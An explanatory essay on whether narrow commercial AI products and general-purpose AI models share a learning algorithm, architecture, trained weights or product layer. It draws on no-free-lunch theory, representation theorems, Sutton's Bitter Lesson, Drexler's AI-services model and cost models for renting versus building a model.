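# Whether commercial narrow AI and general-purpose AI share core technology

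## What narrow, general-purpose and shared technology mean

Narrow AI is a system built or sold to do one task or a small family of tasks, such as catching spam, reading X-rays or answering a shop's customers. General-purpose AI is a system that handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. ChatGPT, for example, can summarise a contract, write a computer program and plan a holiday. General-purpose AI need not match people at everything, unlike "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by 96 experts, classes several existing systems as general-purpose AI but not as AGI.

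"Narrow" describes what a product is for, and "general-purpose" describes how much a system can do, so a product with a narrow use can contain a general-purpose system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the same review, gives the example of a company that designs a customer-service chatbot and runs it on another company's general-purpose system. To customers, the chatbot is a tool for tracking parcels, but the system behind it could also translate a poem or debug a program.

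The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* draws the boundary elsewhere. It separates the AI model, which is the trained component, from the AI system, which is the whole product built around it. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so, and it remains general-purpose after someone adapts it to a narrower set. Any system that contains such a model is general-purpose too. Narrow AI is AI trained for one specific task, with correspondingly limited knowledge. By these definitions, the parcel-chasing chatbot is general-purpose. That classification is sensible for assessing risk, since a restricted product may keep most of its model's abilities. It is less suitable for studying how much narrow and general products have in common, because a narrow product built on a general-purpose model would no longer count as narrow,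 and the answer would follow from the definitions alone.

The range of tasks a system can do is also a matter of degree. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to several jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact and designing cyclic peptides. Those jobs all fall within structural biology, so anyone who thinks a general-purpose system must handle unrelated tasks would call AlphaFold 3 narrow, or at most borderline.

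### Four layers at which two systems can match

A product that uses a neural network has four layers: the learning algorithm, the architecture, the trained weights with their representations, and the product layer. Two products can share some of these layers but not others, so the claim that they "share technology" means little unless it specifies which ones.

**Learning algorithm.** This is the procedure that turns examples into competence. A neural network consists of simple processing nodes in successive rows, joined by connections of varying strength, and each strength is a number called a weight. Before training, the network's outputs are random. The algorithm compares an output with the wanted one, expresses the error as a number, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. Then it moves each weight a small step in the better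 direction, and repeats this over a great many examples. The name for this is gradient descent, and it fits on one line:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here w is a weight, E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula is specific to spam, X-rays or English, so the developers of a spam filter and a general chatbot can both use it unchanged.

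Training methods differ in where the error signal comes from. In supervised learning, people label the examples. In self-supervised learning, the data already contain the answer. For example, the network has to rate "book" above "bicycle" as the missing last word of "I really enjoyed reading your…". In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

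AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows that a common algorithm may imply little about how general a program is. Its developers combined supervised learning and reinforcement learning with a search through possible lines of play. Later versions needed far less human help, and eventually learned without being given the rules of the game in advance. But what each trained program had learned was specific to its game. In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a Stanford University study panel concluded in 2021 that a general method had produced a player that was not general.

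A network's **architecture** is the design, fixed before training, that specifies how many rows of nodes it has, which nodes connect, and what operation each performs. Most leading general-purpose models today use the transformer, an architecture distinguished by a mechanism called attention. As the network processes a word, attention assigns a degree of relevance to the other words in the passage, near or far, and draws on them accordingly.

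Narrow products used transformers well before the public had heard of chatbots built on them. AI100 describes one such product, the grammar checker in Google Docs. Older checkers could flag a misspelling, or a wrong "there" when the neighbouring words revealed the error. The transformer version could flag a word because of another word nine places away. A grammar checker and a general chatbot may therefore have the same architecture, but this is weak evidence that they are closely related, because the transformer design is public and an untrained transformer can do nothing useful.

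**Trained weights and representations.** A trained network's abilities are stored in its weights. The weights determine its representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input. In a network trained on images, the first rows of nodes come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper rows combine these into faces or objects, without programmers specifying any of these features.

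For a general-purpose model, most of this happens in pre-training, when developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a foundation model, a network that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of data, such as radiological images. Developers also apply reinforcement learning at this stage, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and code.

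Two systems can match at this layer in several ways. One may contain a copy of the other's weights. Two networks trained separately may also learn similar representations, even though their weights differ. Distillation is an intermediate case, in which a developer trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, so the small network has its own weights but learns its behaviour from the large one. Because pre-training is expensive, sharing saves the most money at this layer, and most of the dispute about a common core concerns it.

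The **product layer** is everything around the model, including the instructions that accompany each request (the prompt), the databases and other tools the model can call on, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the screen the customer sees. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The product layer can widen what a model does by giving it tools, but it can also narrow what the model does.

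### One customer-service assistant, built four ways

An online furniture shop that wants software to answer customers' messages about late deliveries, refunds and broken parts could build it in at least four ways. If narrow AI is defined by what a system is used for, all of them are narrow AI.

They might begin with hand-written rules. One rule might send the returns form if a message contains the word "refund" and the order is less than thirty days old. The message "the table came with three legs and I want my money back" doesn't contain that word, so it goes to a member of staff, and a programmer adds another rule. This is pure hand-engineering, in which a person solves the task and puts the solution into the system. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) calls it external intelligence, because the intelligence is the programmer's. Such an assistant has no learning algorithm,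 neural network or weights. It could share only some of the product layer with a general-purpose system, such as the chat window or the link to the order database.

Now suppose the shop has an archive of 50,000 old tickets, each of which staff have labelled as a delivery problem, a refund request or a breakage. An engineer trains a small network to predict the label from the message, and ordinary software then sends the matching stock reply. The learning algorithm is gradient descent, as in a general-purpose system. The architecture may be a small transformer or some older design. The weights start at random and are trained only on the tickets, so nothing is carried over from another model. The network will file the three-legged table correctly if the archive holds enough complaints about missing legs, but it will fail on a message in Portuguese if the archive holds none. People still choose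 the categories and write the replies, so some hand-engineering remains. Only an experiment can show whether the network's internal representations resemble those of a far larger general model.

A third team downloads a foundation model whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it on the same tickets together with the answers that staff gave. The team starts with the general model's learning algorithm, architecture and weights. The model can already process Portuguese and has learned that tables usually have four legs, and the tickets add the shop's policies and tone. Fine-tuning then changes the weights. How much of the original range of abilities survives depends on the training, since a network that learns a new task can lose old ones, a problem AI100 discusses as catastrophic interference. The fine-tuned assistant therefore derives its core from the general model, but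 someone would have to measure how much of that core the two still share.

The last team rents access to a general-purpose model over the internet and does no training. It writes a page of instructions telling the model to discuss only the company's orders, be polite, look up the order number before replying, and pass any refund above 500 euros to a person. The assistant can run on the same weights that serve the model's other users. Only its product layer makes it narrow, and that layer again includes a hand-written rule, the refund limit.

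A customer's request for help with physics homework would show the difference. The rule-based assistant has no rule that fits. The network trained on tickets puts the question in the nearest category, perhaps breakages. The fine-tuned model may well answer. The prompted model can answer, and declines only as long as it follows its instructions.

### Where the terms come from

Narrow and general-purpose AI began as two aims of the same field. Voss and Jovanović recount that when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that think, learn and reason as people do. That proved much harder than he had hoped, and researchers turned to solving one type of problem at a time. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the same shift from general problem-solvers to what he called performance programs, which were competent only in particular areas of expertise.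 He expected the field to turn back soon towards programs with general, humanlike competence that would use the specialised ones as tools. The turn took most of three decades, but current general-purpose models do use specialised software in roughly this way.

By the start of the 2000s some researchers wanted a name for the older aim. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Voss and Jovanović instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was by then using "narrow AI" as the opposite of "strong AI". Goertzel disliked "strong", partly because it implied that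 every existing program was "weak", including Deep Blue, which played chess well. He also had doubts about "general", because he thought no real system would ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

The general aim looked remote for years afterwards. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel of experts every five years. Its 2016 report dealt with methods tailored to particular applications. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact*, explained that generalised intelligence was much further off. In September 2021, the next panel judged that all state-of-the-art applications at the time were narrow AI.

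That view reflected its time and, in part, the panel's definition. The AI100 panel reserved "general AI" for systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence, a far higher bar than range alone. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could already translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. The panel called transformers with self-supervised training a promising route to more general systems, and noted that, once trained, they needed little or no further training to reach the best results on difficult narrow tasks. Transformers then advanced further than the panel had expected. The third panel published its report on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One finding listed in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling, meaning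 ever more computing power and data, drove the chief advances in generative AI over the intervening five years. The talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) was to address why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

### Two separate questions

Narrow and general-purpose AI have traditionally had different aims, but they may not need different technology if the same trained network can reach the best results on a narrow task and also handle many others. Theory, controlled experiments and direct comparisons between specialist and generalist systems all provide evidence on whether one core can learn to serve both. Whether commercial developers will build on such a core depends on money and time, and Voss and Jovanović expect the pressure for quick results to push them towards narrow solutions.

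The answers can differ. A general model might do the furniture shop's job well but cost too much per conversation. A small network trained on the shop's own tickets might sort messages more accurately, but the shop might still rent the general model because it could have that model running within a week.

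## Theoretical arguments about whether one core can serve both

The best-known argument against a common core rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, a 1990s result about learning algorithms. As usually interpreted, the theorem means that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible tasks. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often infer from this that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular domains. If that inference is right, a company that wants good results on X-rays needs a learner designed for X-rays.

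### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts beforehand, from the earlier bowls, whether it will be tasty. Eight histories are possible. A learning algorithm here is a rule that assigns a guess to every possible record of earlier bowls, and there are 128 such rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If the eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of one half, so predicting "the same as yesterday" does no better than predicting "the opposite of yesterday" or tossing a coin.

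The theorem extends this count to any task with yes-or-no answers. Let A be a learning algorithm, f the true rule that links cases to answers, and U the assumption that all such rules are equally likely. Then for every A:

E_{f∼U} [error of A on cases outside its training data] = 1/2

The result depends entirely on the assumption U. If every rule is equally likely, a thousand photographs labelled "cat" leave the odds for the next photograph at fifty-fifty, because the examples carry no information about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no good reason to assume it. David Wolpert, who proved the original results, uses U as a mathematical tool in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) and does not recommend it as a description of the world. He concludes that an algorithm performs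 well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems people actually give it.

A weaker statement holds without U. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a task on which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. For example, the rule "the same as yesterday" fails when oatmeal alternates from day to day. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, an assumption about the data built into the learning system. No learner can be best on all conceivable tasks, but this result still allows one that is good on the tiny fraction of them that hospitals, shops and laboratories have. A related theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that it holds when the problems are equally likely and their set stays the same however one reshuffles the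 scores among the candidate solutions. Problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the second condition.

Wolpert fairly objects that showing real tasks are not uniformly distributed does not show which algorithm suits them. Each field's tasks might differ from a uniform distribution in their own way and need their own learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks largely differ from it in the same way, by being simpler. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all possible data have no short program. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits. Yet Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried far below the length that random labels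 would need.

Simplicity also explains why a learner can succeed outside the field for which people designed it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the complexity in bits of the rule the network has learned and n is the number of examples. If a rule takes 10,000 bits and the network learned it from a million examples, its error rate on new data will, with 99% confidence, exceed its training error by no more than about six percentage points. The subject of the data does not enter into the bound. To try this out, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. A bound of this kind accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, although the tables had no spatial structure at all.

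This is good evidence that very different fields can share a learning algorithm, and even an architecture. But a network designed for photographs can do respectably on tables and still lose to a system with structure built in for tables, and only direct tests can show whether it does. Each of these networks was also trained on a single dataset, so their success is weak evidence about whether different fields can share trained weights.

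### When one set of weights can match every specialist

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a theorem about trained models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. What comes next depends on the state of the world that the text describes, and the model's internal encoding separates some states and merges others. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, since the same situation can continue in several ways. Excess loss is whatever a given encoding adds to that minimum, assuming that the model makes the best possible use of the encoding:

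lowest achievable loss = H(Y | C, W) + excess

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token Y given both the context C and the state of the world W. The excess measures how much the correct predictions differ between states that the model merges. It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that its training contexts never distinguish.

In this version of the furniture shop example, a customer's table is equally likely to be delayed, lost or broken on arrival. The shop has two tasks.

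| State of the order | Has the table arrived? | Does the shop owe a new one now? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | No | No |
| Lost | No | Yes |
| Broken on arrival | Yes | Yes |

A delivery specialist can merge "delayed" with "lost" and still answer the delivery question perfectly, but it can only guess at the replacement question in those two states. Each guess adds one bit of loss, and the two states arise two-thirds of the time, so the average excess loss is 2/3 of a bit per replacement question. A replacement specialist can merge "lost" with "broken" and has the same excess loss on the delivery question. A generalist that keeps all three states separate has no excess loss on either question.

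The theorem generalises this. If a generalist has zero excess on an even mixture of tasks, it has zero excess on each of them, because any context that distinguishes two states in one task also occurs in the mixture. It therefore matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. A specialist that merges two states which another task separates must have positive excess on that other task. This excess is at least the combined probability of the two states times the average divergence between their correct predictions. In the shop example, that minimum is 2/3 of a bit.

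The theorem guarantees only that the generalist matches a specialist on the specialist's own task. A generalist could do better when examples are scarce because, as Dalla Riva notes, Baxter (2000) and Maurer and colleagues (2016) showed that tasks which share a representation can be learned from fewer examples. The theorem also applies only to a model with frozen weights. It fits the assistant that rents a general model and adds a prompt, but not the fine-tuned one, because adapting a model to each task changes the encoding.

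### What happens when capacity runs out

The assumption of zero excess is demanding because any set of tasks has a critical encoding size below which some excess is unavoidable. Dalla Riva measures this size by the encoding's entropy. The shop's generalist needs about 1.58 bits to distinguish three equally likely states, while each specialist needs only 0.92. If every model is limited to two codes, both specialists can still be perfect, but a generalist has to merge two states, and whichever two it merges, it falls 2/3 of a bit behind at least one specialist. Specialists therefore do better when all the models are the same size and that size is too small for a generalist. If the shop needs both jobs done, however, two specialists take 1.84 bits in total, more than one generalist.

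A second result concerns which distinctions go first. Suppose every bit of encoding carries a penalty β. Then separating two groups of states pays only if

average gain in prediction > β · h(λ)

where λ is the share of one group within the pair and h(λ) is the entropy of the split. If the replacement question makes up 5% of the shop's training data, separating "delayed" from "lost" gains 0.05 bits on average and costs β, so the model does better to merge them once β exceeds 0.05. The distinction between "lost" and "broken", which the delivery question needs, is worth 0.95 bits and survives much longer. A general model under such pressure would give up rare distinctions early, and those may be the ones a hospital or law firm is paying for.

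Dalla Riva trained very small transformers on Lisp code and varied how much of the code kept its brackets. A network trained without brackets could not distinguish properly bracketed code from scrambled code. When a tenth of the training code had brackets, the difference in predictability between the two was 0.46, compared with 0.78 when all of it did. A small share of specialised data thus produced more than half of the full sensitivity, which suggests that a general-purpose model does not need as much data from a field as a specialised model does.

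The theorem does not establish whether commercial models come near zero excess, because it identifies the best possible encoding without guaranteeing that ordinary training will find it. The penalty β models a pressure toward simplicity, and Dalla Riva does not claim that gradient descent applies it. A model may also encode a distinction but fail to use it in its answer. It seems safest to read the theorem as a proof that generality does not inherently reduce accuracy, though it still can when capacity, data or training is insufficient.

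### Whether hand-built knowledge lasts

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the supply were fixed.

Sutton finds that in several fields built-in knowledge helped at first, progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning at scale. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded in a similar way about twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition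 sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that used more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced early methods that searched for edges or used hand-designed features.

Sutton chose his four cases to make a point, so they are not a representative sample, and two of them are board games, where a program can generate its own practice. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the pattern keeps recurring but asks what range of problems it holds for. Sutton's lesson is also about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow program, as it did with AlphaGo. His history is therefore much more direct evidence that narrow and general-purpose AI can share a learning algorithm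 than that they can share weights.

The best reply to Sutton is that the winning systems still contain much structure that people chose. The chess program ran on special hardware and software. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, and certain kinds of invariance. Programs can now search for better architectures, but Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that people still had to define the search space, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. The no-free-lunch results also support this reply, since a learner must make some assumptions in order to learn.

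This reply refutes the idea that a system can do without human choices, but Sutton's argument doesn't depend on that idea. He thinks people should build in only the methods for finding things out. Convolution is close to that, because it contains no description of a tumour or a cat and works for both X-rays and holiday photographs. The two sides disagree about how specific the built-in structure has to be. The trend has favoured Sutton so far. Goldblum and colleagues describe architectures across many fields converging on the transformer. Structure designed for molecules or tables may still be useful.

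### General capability from many bounded services

Drexler proposed that AI could become generally capable without any single system that does everything, an outcome he called "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A collection of these services is general because some of them develop new ones. If a customer wants something no existing service provides, development services interpret the request, suggest a design, build and test the system, and monitor it in use.

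In this model, narrow products share a great deal, but mostly during development, when they draw on common training methods, software toolkits, automated design and pooled experience. Self-driving cars, for example, can all improve from the millions of miles their fleet drives each day. The finished product stays focused because a translation service does not need the systems used to build it, and a stable product with one purpose is easier to test before release. Drexler also separates learning from competence. A general learning algorithm makes it possible to acquire any skill, but time, information and resources limit how many skills a system acquires. He concludes that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine well-focused ones.

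Developments since 2019 support, in one respect, the critics who expect more unified systems to win. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, still accepts much of it but objects that it neglected foundation models. The report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler's favourite example, translation, shows why they often don't. He thought translation would improve with knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and a network that has learned all that for translation has learned much of what other services need. Training a separate network for each service would repeat much of that learning.

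Another reply is that some owners will want to give a system an open-ended goal, such as making money, and let it decide what to do next, which bounded services do not allow. Drexler answers that services can include task-focused agents, and that a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals would add danger but little value. His slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describe such an agent as "uniquely valuable" on one model and "needlessly risky" on the other. Both could be true, since an owner who expects to keep the profit may not be deterred by a risk to everyone.

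The reply about foundation models weakens the idea of separate cores more than the idea of services. The furniture shop's prompted assistant is a bounded service, and it runs on general weights. Drexler's follow-up, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* and written after the release of GPT-4, takes large language models into account and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The idea of services can therefore describe how companies package AI even if most of their products use the same network.

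### Many circuits or one procedure

The shared network may be a large collection of task-specific circuits, groups of connections that each do one job, such as conjugating French verbs or matching brackets. Training would have put these circuits in one network because they can share storage and some early processing. Alternatively, the network may have learned a single procedure for working out what situation a text describes and what follows from it. It may use this procedure for verbs, refunds and X-ray reports alike, in which case no part of the network would be specific to refunds.

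Dalla Riva's theorem determines which states a perfect model keeps apart, but not how the model computes with them, so it is compatible with both shared and separate procedures. The shop's generalist could store two separate lists of answers, or it could compute the table's position and derive both answers from that. The simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues describe favours a single procedure where tasks overlap, because a program that reuses one routine is shorter than one with several copies of it. Reuse doesn't shorten the program when the tasks have nothing in common.

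Researchers can test whether a general model is a collection of separate circuits or a single procedure by removing parts of it. If it is a collection, a developer could keep only the refund circuits and have a small network that still handles refunds. If it is a single procedure, removing the model's ability to do physics would also damage its answers about refunds, and a good refund assistant would need the whole core. Real models may fall somewhere in between, with shared early stages and separable later ones. In that case, the useful measurement is how much a developer can remove before the refund answers get worse.

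## Economic arguments about pressure to deploy

Peter Voss, who wrote *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* with Mlađan Jovanović, bases his argument about commercial pressure on his experience as founder of Adaptive AI, which sold software that automated companies' telephone services. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, an undated interview, he says that hardcoding human knowledge into a system is "always quicker and cheaper", so a firm that needs good results drifts away from generality. He responded by moving the research into a second company, AGI Innovations, funded by Adaptive AI's income.

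Suppose a bank gives a software firm six weeks to make its telephone system handle calls about lost cards. A programmer can write that dialogue by hand in a month. Improving the underlying engine until it can learn such dialogues from examples might take a year, and the bank's customers would notice no difference. The firm faces the same choice when the next client wants appointment bookings. If it writes the dialogue by hand each time, after ten contracts it will have ten dialogues and the same engine it started with.

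Voss's "always" is too strong, because a programmer can only hardcode what somebody can explain. Transformer's news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Voss's own history also complicates his claim. His telephone product ran on an "intelligence engine" that his team had built with general intelligence in mind, so product and research began with a common core. The pressure he describes affected what the firm improved next.

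Voss later pursued both aims in one company, Aigo.ai. An episode of Intel's podcast *InTechnology* describes it as working towards AGI while selling a chatbot to firms such as 1-800-Flowers.

### The Narrow AI Trap

Voss and Jovanović call this drift the "Narrow AI Trap". People want to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time, so they fall back on hand-engineering even when they aim to build a general system. The pressure comes from customers, from investors who want impressive demonstrations, and from researchers who want to beat existing benchmarks, on which an early general system would probably do badly. Voss and Jovanović think that even a well-funded project with a good theory can fall into the trap.

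A single good result can't show whether a team wrote its solution by hand or had a system learn it, since both kinds of solution may score the same. The difference appears when the task changes, because a programmer then has to revise the hand-written solution.

In 2023 Voss and Jovanović also argued that language models were extremely unlikely to reach AGI with relatively minor enhancements. Their main reasons were that the models rely on correlations and so lack robust reasoning, and that they acquire almost all their knowledge before release and do not keep learning from experience.

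Later evidence has weakened the argument about reasoning. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system explores unfamiliar environments without written instructions and has to work out the goal, how the environment behaves and what to do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It is hard to maintain that a system with these scores cannot reason about anything new, though a defender of the 2023 paper could reply that three years of development were not a minor enhancement.

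The argument about learning has held up better. Preserving a model's reasoning during a task gives it notes to work from but doesn't change its weights. Goertzel was still making the same criticism in 2026, when he said in Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* that transformer models return to the same parameters with each new interaction.

Voss and Jovanović may still be right that today's models are not AGI as they define it. But companies do sell general-purpose systems, so commercial pressure evidently did not stop every developer from building a general core, possibly because of the costs involved.

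### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration with invented costs. A firm has n tasks to automate. Building a separate system for each by hand costs h per task, or nh in total. Alternatively, the firm can build a general core for a fixed cost F and adapt it to each task for a, which comes to F + na. The core is cheaper when

n > F / (h − a)

Suppose hand-building a system costs $400,000 per task (h), building the core costs $70 million (F), and each task done with the core costs another $50,000 (a). The core then saves $350,000 per task and pays for itself after 200 tasks, when both methods have cost $80 million. A firm with one product would spend $400,000 on hand-building or just over $70 million on the core, so Voss's advice is obviously right for that firm. The advice is also right at the second task and the tenth, so a firm that decides one contract at a time may never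 build the core, even if it eventually serves 300 clients.

The 200 tasks need not belong to one firm, however. A developer can pay F once and rent the core to everybody, and each customer then pays only for adaptation and use. Let p be the rental price of a call, meaning one request to the model, and let s be what a call costs on a specialist system that the firm has built for itself. Renting is cheaper as long as the number of calls over the product's life stays below

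(h − a) / (p − s)

If h and a stay the same, renting costs $0.002 per call and running a specialist costs $0.0002 per call, the threshold is $350,000 divided by $0.0018, or about 194 million calls. The furniture shop, with perhaps 10,000 messages a month, would take more than 1,600 years to reach it. A telephone company with a million calls a day would reach it in a little over six months, so it should build its own specialist.

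Pressure to ship favours hand-building when the alternative is to create a general core, but it favours renting once somebody else has created one. If the specialist takes two months longer to launch and each month of delay costs $100,000, the threshold in this second comparison rises to about 306 million calls. Better programming tools would lower the threshold, to about 83 million calls if they halved h to $200,000 and left a unchanged.

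The model leaves out accuracy, privacy, response times and the risk of depending on a supplier. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a firm might rent a core and still write many rules around it by hand.

### What falling prices do to the threshold

The price of using a language model of a given ability has fallen in every study that has measured it, but estimates of the rate vary enormously. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price of reaching particular benchmark scores fell at rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

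In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found slower price declines, mostly between 5-fold and 10-fold. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. This matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, and an answer that uses ten times as many tokens can cost more even if each token is cheaper. Their data also began in April 2024, after the first and perhaps unusually steep price falls.

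*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, finding that the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. This estimate covers the whole market, while most of the faster ones follow only the cheapest model that reaches some score. One of those, which Zhu attributes to Emberson and Roodman (2026), is that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

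The table applies one year of each rate to the $0.002 price of a rented call, assuming that the specialist still costs $0.0002 a call and that per-call prices change at the same rate as the prices in each study.

| Estimate | Price divided each year by | Renting is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 194 million calls |
| Zhu, the same models over time | 1.07 | 210 million |
| Zhu, a given capability | 1.67 | 350 million |
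| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest-scoring models | 1.7 | 358 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower end of main range | 5 | 1.75 billion |
| Epoch AI, slowest milestone | 9 | 15.8 billion |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13 | any number |

In the last row, a rented call has become cheaper than running the specialist, so the firm would not save money by building its own system. That result assumes the specialist's running cost stays constant, which is unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a 3-fold yearly improvement to better algorithms and part of the rest to better hardware, and a firm's own system can benefit from both. If p and s fall by the same factor, the threshold rises by that factor, so a 13-fold fall in both would raise it to about 2.5 billion calls.

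The rows with slower price declines are probably more relevant to many narrow products. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the best scores on a set of hard science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. Sorting furniture complaints is likely to need ability that was already cheap. Firms also don't get the larger savings automatically. In Zhu's data, the prices of existing models barely moved, and the whole decline came from new models that were more capable at similar prices. To benefit, a customer has to switch models and test the product again, which incurs part of the cost a again.

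A firm that always uses the newest model may even see its costs rise. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. If p tripled to $0.006, the threshold would drop to about 60 million calls.

It is also unclear whether prices are still falling. Zhu's index did not decline between January and July 2026, though its uncertainty range allows for a moderate fall or a rise. Zhu also could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what a customer pays for. This is only weak evidence against a decline, because the task data covered few of the cheapest models and relied on a single measurement of each model's token use. List prices also omit the discounts that large customers negotiate. The general trend of recent years still favours renting, but a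 13-fold saving next year is not a safe assumption for a budget.

### How a developer and its customers divide the work

Customers who rent a core still have to decide how much to build on top of it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a generalist, who develops the core, and a specialist, who adapts it to one field. They first agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist then pays to bring the technology to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to pay to raise it further. In one example, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If the revenue is also 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5.

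It might seem that a generalist with all the bargaining power would keep everything. With costs that grow with the square of the improvement, Laufer and colleagues show that this can be a mistake. Let δ be the generalist's share, and let c₀ and c₁ set how expensive improvement is for the generalist and the specialist. The best choices are then

generalist's improvement = δ / 2c₀  
specialist's improvement = (1 − δ) / 2c₁

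Suppose each unit of performance earns $1 million, and an improvement of x units costs the generalist (x²/18) million dollars and the specialist half as much.

| Generalist's share | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 units | 0 | $9 million | $4.5 million | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 6 units | 6 units | $12 million | $6 million | $3 million |

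The generalist earns more by giving up a third of the revenue, because the specialist can improve the product at lower cost but will do so only for a share. If the specialist's costs are at least as high as the generalist's, a generalist with full bargaining power keeps all the revenue. When neither side has full bargaining power, most of the bargaining rules that Laufer and colleagues examine still lead to sharing, even if one side's costs are far higher. Either side can walk away, which would leave no product to sell if there is only one specialist.

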